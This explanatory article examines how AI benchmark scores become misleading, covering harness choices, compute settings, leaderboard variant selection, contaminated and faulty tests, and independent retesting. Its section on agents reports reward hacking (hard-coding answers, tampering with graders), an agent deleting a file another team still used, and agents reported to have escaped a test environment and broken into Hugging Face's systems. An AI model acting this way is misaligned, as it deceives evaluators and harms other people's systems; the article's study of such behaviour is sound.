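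NVIDIA's headline claim was that software had made the GB300 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1. It reported 2,907 tokens per second per GPU in September 2025 and 8,064 in April, and credited its partner Nebius with the result. In the same post, NVIDIA announced a record 1,555,110 tokens per second on 288 GPUs. That is about 5,400 per GPU, only 1.9 times the September figure. A reader who saw both claims could easily assume that the record system was 2.7 times as fast per chip.

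The gain also depends on the starting point. The September 2025 figure came from the first round to include DeepSeek-R1, when no other platform entered the test and Nvidia's software for it was new. That figure, from entry 5.1-0072, had shown Blackwell Ultra's advantage over Hopper, and seven months later it served as the slow baseline. AMD's headline gain, 3.1-fold on Llama 2 70B, is a different measure because it compares a new chip with an older one and also includes software improvements.

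Nvidia also said the speed-up cut the cost of producing each token by more than 60%. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026), token cost is not an official MLPerf metric, and Nvidia calculated it as the reciprocal of throughput. A 2.77-fold speed-up lowers the cost per token by 64% if nothing else changes. The cost claim is therefore the speed claim in different units, and a customer would save that much only with enough work to keep the faster machine busy.

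Readers can check some of this through the footnotes, but not all of it. In Nvidia's post, the footnote to the 2.7-fold claim cites entry 6.0-0081, while the table with the 8,064 figure cites three other v6.0 entries. The post's table of records draws on seven entries and gives no GPU counts. For GPT-OSS 120B, that table lists 1,046,150 tokens per second offline, 1.5% more than AMD's 1,031,070, but only AMD's announcement gives its GPU count, which is 94. Nvidia's server figure, 1,096,770, is higher than its offline figure. Latency limits normally make the server scenario slower than offline, so the two Nvidia figures probably come from systems of different sizes.

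NVIDIA counted 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined, without explaining what counts as a win. It was the only platform entered in the new interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1. If uncontested tests count as wins, the total partly reflects how many tests a company enters.

### Why there is no overall score

An official overall score would stop vendors from choosing their own headlines, but it would require weighting the tests. MLPerf's designers thought no weighting would suit every user, and AMD's figures show why. AMD's machine is 5% ahead of the B200 on the geometric mean of its six results, the kind of average SPEC uses. But it would be 7% slower for a company that only generates videos and 19% faster for one that runs Llama for interactive chat.

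Missing entries are a bigger problem for an overall score. If the score left out skipped tests, companies would gain by skipping the ones they do worst on. If it counted them as zero in a geometric mean, any company that skipped a test would score zero overall, which in April would have been every company except Nvidia.

MLCommons lets people combine results into their own scores and publish them if they cite the underlying results and explain the method, but they must label the combined score as unverified, even if every result in it passed review.

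## How self-reported model scores go wrong

MLPerf's rules cover the speed of machines. A company announcing a new AI model usually includes a table of the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and has normally run those tests itself. Each developer chooses its own test settings and publishes on its own launch day, without competitors first reviewing the code and logs.

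Developers have good reasons to do the testing themselves. Customers want figures on launch day, and nobody else can run an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. The model version, computing allowance and grading are also typically still changing in the final days before a launch, according to Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). MLPerf's calendar puts 26 days between submission and publication, and few model developers would wait that long. Most first scores will therefore come from the developer.

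### Different harnesses

The MMLU benchmark is a list of multiple-choice questions with four options each. To score a model on a benchmark, somebody has to write a harness, the code and settings that put the questions to the model and grade its answers. In 2023, people noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score on a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, than in Meta's own paper.

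Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the search for the cause. The company put the same models through three widely used harnesses. One came from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, one was Stanford's HELM, and one was by EleutherAI, a non-profit lab whose code the ranking used. The prompts differed slightly (EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject, for example), and the grading differed a lot:

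- Berkeley's code looks at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer.
- HELM takes the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary, which has to be the right letter.
- EleutherAI's code, in the version used at the time, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

Suppose a model gives 30% to the word "The", 25% to the correct letter and less to each of the other three letters. Berkeley's code marks the question right and HELM marks it wrong. Under the third method, answer length matters because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Unless the code corrects for length, a three-token answer at 50% per token gets 12.5%, while a six-token answer at 60% per token gets 4.7%.

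| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by about seven points under the first two harnesses and loses by four under the third. Falcon-7B scores close to the 25% expected from random guessing in one column and ahead of LLaMA-7B in another. Meta had used code adapted from Berkeley's, so its published score and the ranking's were both honest measurements of different things. EleutherAI's contributors then changed their code to match Berkeley's. Problems continued after that change, and Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate MMLU ranking with standard prompts that lets readers see every raw prompt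 and prediction.

Grading code still causes scoring errors. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the change raised Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the company's combined index and the larger Llama 4 Maverick from 49 to 50. The gap shrank from 13 points to 7, although neither model had changed.

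For agents, the harness also includes the tools the model can use, so its effect can be larger still. In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. OpenAI replied, correctly, that the harness, the reasoning level and other factors all affect results, and 63% was still well ahead of every other public model. But if a chart compared the 99.99% with a rival's score from the standard harness, about 37 points of the gap would come from the harness.

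Scores on the same benchmark can be based on different numbers of questions. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of that test's 500 programming tasks, the ones it has validated on its own machines. A model that solves 400 of the 484 gets 82.6%. On all 500, it would get between 80.0% and 83.2%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. Scores can also depend on how the model is hosted. In August 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, described how the open model gpt-oss-120B scored differently at different hosting companies, and how the results changed after some of them fixed their set-ups.

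Before comparing two scores, a reader should look for the name and version of the harness, the number of questions, and the tools each model had. If a table footnote gives these details for only one of the models, the difference in scores could come mostly from a difference in harnesses.

### Unequal effort

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and they usually do better with more computing time, so a developer can raise a score by spending more per question than any customer would.

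In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 and said the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished maths problems. Other models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and reported on 18 April that it scored about 10%.

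OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the demonstration that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Extra compute can raise a score by allowing more attempts at each problem. For example, a model that has a 10% chance on each attempt and can recognise a correct answer when it finds one would solve 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of problems with three attempts at each. The gain would normally be smaller on real problems, because a model that fails a hard one usually fails it again.

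Epoch listed three possible explanations: a more powerful internal set-up at OpenAI, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an older version with 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer one with 290. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) takes the case as a reminder to check version numbers. But if the newer version contains the older one, the different problem sets can't explain the whole gap. o3's 10% score on the newer version equals 29 problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those, well short of 25%.

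The model had also changed before release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every computing level on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports a similar drop on the foundation's own reasoning tests. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou acknowledged that the production model might show such disparities because OpenAI had optimised it for speed and real-world use. He said it was still a much better model for customers.

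OpenAI's defence has some merit, because the results it published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's alongside the headline 25%. But OpenAI did not reproduce the 25% with the product it eventually sold, and no rule like MLPerf's for preview systems required it to.

OpenAI is now more open about this. Its announcement of Astra carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The effort level can make a large difference. The same page briefly listed a score of 11.5% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, up from 5.5% in an earlier version of the page. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it does not sell for Sol, and that it was looking into changing the number back.

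A score without a stated effort level, or with a label like "preview" or "internal", is best read as an upper limit on the performance a buyer can expect. If the developer reports the cost per question, a buyer can judge whether anyone would pay that much to run the model.

### The best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, asks visitors to vote between two anonymous answers to the same question and uses the votes to score each model. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when the site's separate ranking for image questions was included.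 The paper found none from academic labs.

Picking the best of several variants raises the score even if all are equally good, just as picking the fastest of many runs shortens a training time. If a single score has standard error σ, the highest of n scores will, on average, exceed the true value by σ times a factor that depends only on n. For two variants, the factor is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% ranges, as is usual, the standard error σ of each score is about 21 / 1.96, or 11 points.

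| Equal variants tested | Factor | Expected boost to the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The first few extra variants help most. A boost of 22 points can move a model several places, even on a scale that runs past 1400. The two identical copies were only 17 points apart, and four other companies' or labs' models sat between them.

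LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple method above gives a similar answer. Against evenly matched opponents, the error is 11 points after about 1,000 votes and 6.4 after 3,000, and 2.25 × 6.4 is about 14 points.

LMArena also points out that new votes keep arriving after a company chooses its winning variant, and those votes have no selection bias. If the company chooses after 1,000 votes per variant and the winner then collects another 1,000, the 22-point boost falls to 11. After 9,000 new votes it is about 2. This argument holds in the long run, but most of the publicity comes in the first days. LMArena has since said that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh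 votes. By the same arithmetic, that would remove about half the boost for a company that chose after 2,000 votes.

LMArena is right to criticize the most quoted number in the paper by Singh and colleagues, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and choosing the best. Elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 50 points from 20 variants. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is expected to be 1.87 above. The first gain therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Noise alone gives 11, so the simulated gains mostly reflect how different Singh and colleagues assumed the variants to be.

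Variants do differ in practice, however. The same team entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds if the site's visitors want what the companies' customers want. A company with 27 attempts can also find the version that best suits the voters' taste, and Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address this incentive to game the system.

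Testing more variants also gives companies more data, because they see the questions that visitors ask their models. Cohere, which makes the Aya models and employs several of the paper's authors, received 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. It also says that any company may test as many variants as it has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine.

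In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta got that score with a chat-optimised version, labelled "Experimental", that it had not released. When LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked 32nd, The Decoder reports.

Luck in picking among variants can't explain most of Maverick's drop. At the score spacing in the identical-copies experiment, 22 points would be worth about five places, and Maverick fell thirty. The experimental version behaved differently from the released one, writing longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it dropped from second to fifth when LMArena corrected for style alone.

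In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please voters. Meta said it experimented with many versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality elsewhere on hosting services that were still setting up the model. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had barely been involved with the language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

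The simplest defence is to compare the exact name of the tested model with that of the model on offer. Llama 4's discrepancy was visible in the label. Finding out how many variants went unpublished is much harder. A reader who sees a new model lead by ten or twenty points after a week of voting should wait for more votes.

### Memorised answers and faulty graders

A model that has seen the test questions during training may answer them correctly from memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text and code. Grading errors also distort scores, normally by lowering them. SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard programming test, had both faults, and they made each other worse.

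SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024, using three engineers to screen each task. In February 2026 it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

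OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the hidden tests demanded details that the problem report never mentioned. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One human fix had dealt with three bugs, but the task described only the third.
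- The remaining 7 had assorted other faults.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already close to that ceiling. OpenAI had audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the rest may include more faulty ones.

A model can pass unfair tests by remembering details that the task leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole field had gained in the previous six months.

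OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix to one task from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task from little more than its ID number. This shows that all three had seen some of the tasks, but the test didn't measure how many points each gained as a result, so nobody can correct the scores to produce a fair ranking.

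The audit is more believable than a complaint about a rival's test would be, because it found faults in a test that OpenAI had built and used in its own safety decisions. However, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken too. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

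Some faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes through. The best models had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones through luck, memory or lenient grading.

Outsiders can't search a developer's training data, but they can check whether the questions and answers were on the public internet before the model's training ended. If they were, some contamination is likely. Scores higher than a fair grader should give are another sign of contamination. Private questions help if the developer has no copy. FrontierMath's problems were private, but OpenAI had paid for them. It commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test and, according to Crouse, owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch had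 not explained the relationship clearly enough.

### Weak baselines and missing error bars

When a company launches a model, its table of benchmark scores usually includes competitors' models. The company has as little reason to find the best settings for those models as a chip maker has to tune a rival's machine, and the competitors have no say over the scores it reports for them. MLPerf avoids this problem by having each company tune and submit its own entry.

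The numbers in such tables can be surprisingly unstable. On 3 and 4 September 2026, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. Astra's score on the hardest level of FrontierMath stayed at 97.6%, but the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved twice. All the published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so the changes are easier to read as counts:

| Copy of the page | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead |
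|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 97.6% (40 of 41) | 87.8% (36) | 4 problems |
| 3 September, 5:17 p.m. | 97.6% (40 of 41) | 78% (32) | 8 problems |
| 4 September, evening | 97.6% (40 of 41) | 83% (34) | 6 problems |

Astra's lead doubled within three hours, although its own score did not change. This may not have been deliberate. Forlini notes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, and the revisions raised two of Anthropic's scores by one to two points on another test, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also lowered and then restored the score of its own older model, Sol, on the same maths problems. An OpenAI spokesperson said most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that the company had made fixes so the figures were its best estimate of the available models.

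If the noise is that large, the table should show it. The formula behind MLPerf's query counts also gives its size. With 34 right out of 41, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 41), or 5.9 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 12 points either way. This treats the 41 problems as a sample of all the similar problems somebody could have written, which suits a reader who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics in general.

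All three of Fable's scores are within that range of one another. Astra's lead of six problems is probably real, because the gap of 14.6 points is about 2.3 times its standard error. The lead of four in the first copy is less certain, at 1.7 times its standard error. A bar chart without error bars makes both leads look equally certain.

Some changes on the page were too big for this kind of noise to explain. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. If the test had 500 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 0.9 points, so a fall of 2.2 points would more likely come from a change of method. Outsiders could not calculate this properly because, as Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune, the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. They also said that companies can quickly rerun an evaluation under different conditions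 and that doing so helps their marketing.

xAI faced accusations in 2025 of publishing misleading launch charts for its Grok 3 model. A launch chart's scores for rival models are most trustworthy when they are the rivals' own best published figures, with links, or when someone has run every model the same way. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes how SWE-bench's organisers did the latter, using one small agent for all the models. Buyers can conclude almost nothing from a difference of two or three points if a chart gives neither error bars nor the number of questions.

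### Agents that cheat on the task

An agent can also produce a false score by itself through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the work. It might look up a published solution, hard-code the expected answers to a programming task, or interfere with the grading program, and the log would still record a pass.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

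| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It also covers an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

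These rates can't be used to correct a benchmark score because they describe Gray Swan's scenarios. An agent that cheats in half of those might cheat much less, or more, on a programming test. Correcting a score requires reading the runs behind it, as Kouremetis (2026) did in *Every Model Cheats* for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 41.5% × (1 − 0.371), or 26.1%.

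Some models' scores were inflated by as much as five times. The figures for single models are rough because they rest on 23 runs per prompt, but the average is based on 506 runs per prompt. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under these instructions.

Other estimates are far lower. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis writes that Anthropic reported nearly 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating. Readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether the score was nearly right, as it would be at NIST's rate, or badly wrong, as it would be at Kouremetis's.

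The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got results in between. It found cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, with 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's in AISI's tests, but Gray Swan found the reverse for the newest models. The models and tasks differ between the two studies, so we can't tell from either ranking which company's agents are more honest in general.

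AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive, and warns that cheating can make evaluations overstate what a model can do. The institute reviews the runs behind its published capability results by hand. A developer can do the same for its own tests, and is often the only one with the transcripts. Its reported agent scores are more useful if it also says how many successful runs somebody read and whether the cheated ones counted as failures. If cheating accounts for 5% of one model's passes and 30% of another's, reported scores of 70% and 72% would drop to 66.5% and 50.4% once those passes were counted as failures.

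## Independent checks of model scores

Readers who distrust a developer's own scores can look for scores from outside testers. The organisation that wrote a test may run it on new models, or a research institute or testing company may rerun a public test. Models have no equivalent of MLPerf's peer review, in which submitters check each other's machines. Outside testers usually have no model of their own to promote, but they depend on developers for access and can't see what happens behind the developer's interface.

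### How ARC Prize tests a model

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has an unusually explicit procedure. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a puzzle and returns a grid as its answer. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, puts the model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. Under the testing policy that ARC Prize publishes, its staff do the following:

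1. They write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits.
2. They run the foundation's open-source test code, which sends the tasks to the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that paying customers' programs use. Web search and other tools stay off unless the file turns them on.
3. They publish the score with the cost at retail prices. For ARC-AGI-3 they also publish a replay of each game.

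If the model is not yet on sale, the result must appear within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't delay it. This stops a developer from launching a model and holding back a poor score. The rule doesn't cover versions that a developer tests but never releases, so developers could in principle still gain an advantage by trying many private variants, the practice that caused the dispute over LMArena.

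ARC Prize divides its tasks by secrecy. Anyone can use the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, whose developers must agree not to retain the tasks. The private tasks are for its yearly competition, and very few people have access to them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, acknowledges that the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 carry some risk of leaking, because they have passed through commercial APIs.

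Testing on hidden tasks can reveal differences between programs that public scores miss. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on public tasks with scores on hidden, "semi-private" ones. A program that had won the 2020 competition got 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones, while a system by Ryan Greenblatt got 42% and 43%.

ARC Prize now accepts an outside team's score only if the results on the public and hidden sets differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The 2020 program's gap of 22 points would be too large. The 15-point limit is much weaker when scores are low, since a system that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the hidden ones would pass.

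The foundation also tracks the gap between scores on the public and semi-private sets over time. Public tasks are easier to overfit, so if commercial models start doing almost as well on the semi-private set, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The foundation's main defence is to release a new version of the test about once a year.

### One model with scores of 100% and 70.3%

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses memory features the developer built for its own models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness.

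OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how memory can make such a difference. OpenAI's engineers looked into why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on the games. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so in a long game the model could no longer see its first moves.

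OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

About five weeks later, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's results on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

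| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

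The model performed better and cost less with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. Developers usually report the effort setting but often omit the harness, which mattered far more here.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now reports both results and labels them.

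The harness can even change which model scores highest. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. On the standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Fable, about eleven points ahead of Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%. Using a single fixed harness doesn't solve this, because any harness suits some models better than others. The standard one probably favours models that write good notes to themselves.

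According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would rule out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allow general API settings that every customer can use. He accepts that developers will then use different settings, provided the settings and the cost are clear. SPEC similarly bans "benchmark specials" but lets testers pick a better compiler.

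Reports of a score can easily omit the harness that produced it. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traces how GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the newer model were nearly thirteen times better. Astra's score came from an adapter, while Sol's came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. TNW admits that it had published the faulty comparison itself.

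A harness also has to stay the same over time for its scores to be directly comparable. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. Scores from before the change come from a slightly different test, so a reader comparing them with later scores needs to know which prompt each model saw.

### Institutes and companies that rerun tests

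Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test models from many developers, mostly on benchmarks that other people wrote. Epoch's rerun of FrontierMath cast doubt on OpenAI's score for o3.

Artificial Analysis often reports less impressive results than developers do at launch. TNW reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. This was the same score as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Developers choose which tests to include in their launch tables, so an outsider who gives every model the same tests is more likely to include those that went badly.

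A combined index makes models easy to rank, but the ranking depends on the settings and the version of the index. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November only at its highest reasoning setting. One step lower, it tied with its main rivals at 62. Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, had Astra level with Fable.

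Astra's scores of 61 in September and 62 in November are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the index between them. The day after publishing the first score, it replaced the index with version 4.2, which added harder tasks and more private test sets. By November the index had reached version 5.0.1.

### Comparing hosted models with a reference copy

When a model's weights are public, many companies sell access to it, and each runs it differently. A tester can run a careful copy and measure the companies' versions against it, much as MLPerf does with its reference implementations. Artificial Analysis does this for its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It hosts each model itself, using the developer's official weights at the recommended precision, and publishes the whole set-up.

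The November 2026 version covers six models and 103 commercial endpoints, the web addresses at which companies sell access. Every endpoint takes the same three tests:

| Test | Tasks | Repeats | Answers per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (using other programs) | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Scientific reasoning | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Recall from long texts | 25 | 25 | 625 |

For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's score by the reference's score. The index is the unweighted average of the three ratios, scaled so that 100 means level with the reference.

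Suppose an endpoint gets 48%, 50% and 52% in three repeats of the tool-calling test, and the reference gets 58%, 59% and 60%. The averages are 50% and 59%, so the ratio is 84.7. A common way to work out its uncertainty goes like this:

1. The endpoint's repeats have a standard deviation of 2 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 1.15 points, which is 2.3% of its average.
2. The reference's standard error is 0.58 points, or 1.0% of its average.
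3. The combined relative error is √(2.3² + 1.0²), or 2.5%. On a ratio of 84.7, that is 2.1 points.
4. The 95% interval is about 1.96 × 2.1 = 4.2 points either way, so it runs from about 80.5 to 88.9.

The whole interval is under 100, so this endpoint has lost accuracy on tool calling. With only three repeats, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and a stricter calculation would widen the interval.

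Artificial Analysis applies the rule to the whole index. An endpoint is in line with the reference if its interval includes 100, and below it if the entire interval is under 100. By this rule, 79 endpoints were in line and 24 were below.

Chance could explain some of the 24. An endpoint exactly as good as the reference would have an interval entirely under 100 about 2.5% of the time. Among 103 such endpoints, that would happen to two or three, so chance can't explain all 24.

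Failing to flag an endpoint that is worse than the reference is the more common mistake. The intervals on the index average about 4.3 points either way, so an endpoint normally has to score below 95.7 to count as worse. An endpoint that actually kept 97% of the reference's accuracy would be caught only a little more than a quarter of the time. MLPerf could not enforce its requirement of 99% of the reference's accuracy with intervals this wide.

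A reference score can also be too high by chance. All 26 endpoints for one model, GLM-5.3, scored below the reference score of 100, and the best got 99.3. If the 16 endpoints that counted as in line were as good as the reference, about half of them should have scored above it. Perhaps every commercial host loses a little accuracy, or perhaps the reference happened to score high in its own runs, which would lower the relative score of every endpoint for that model.

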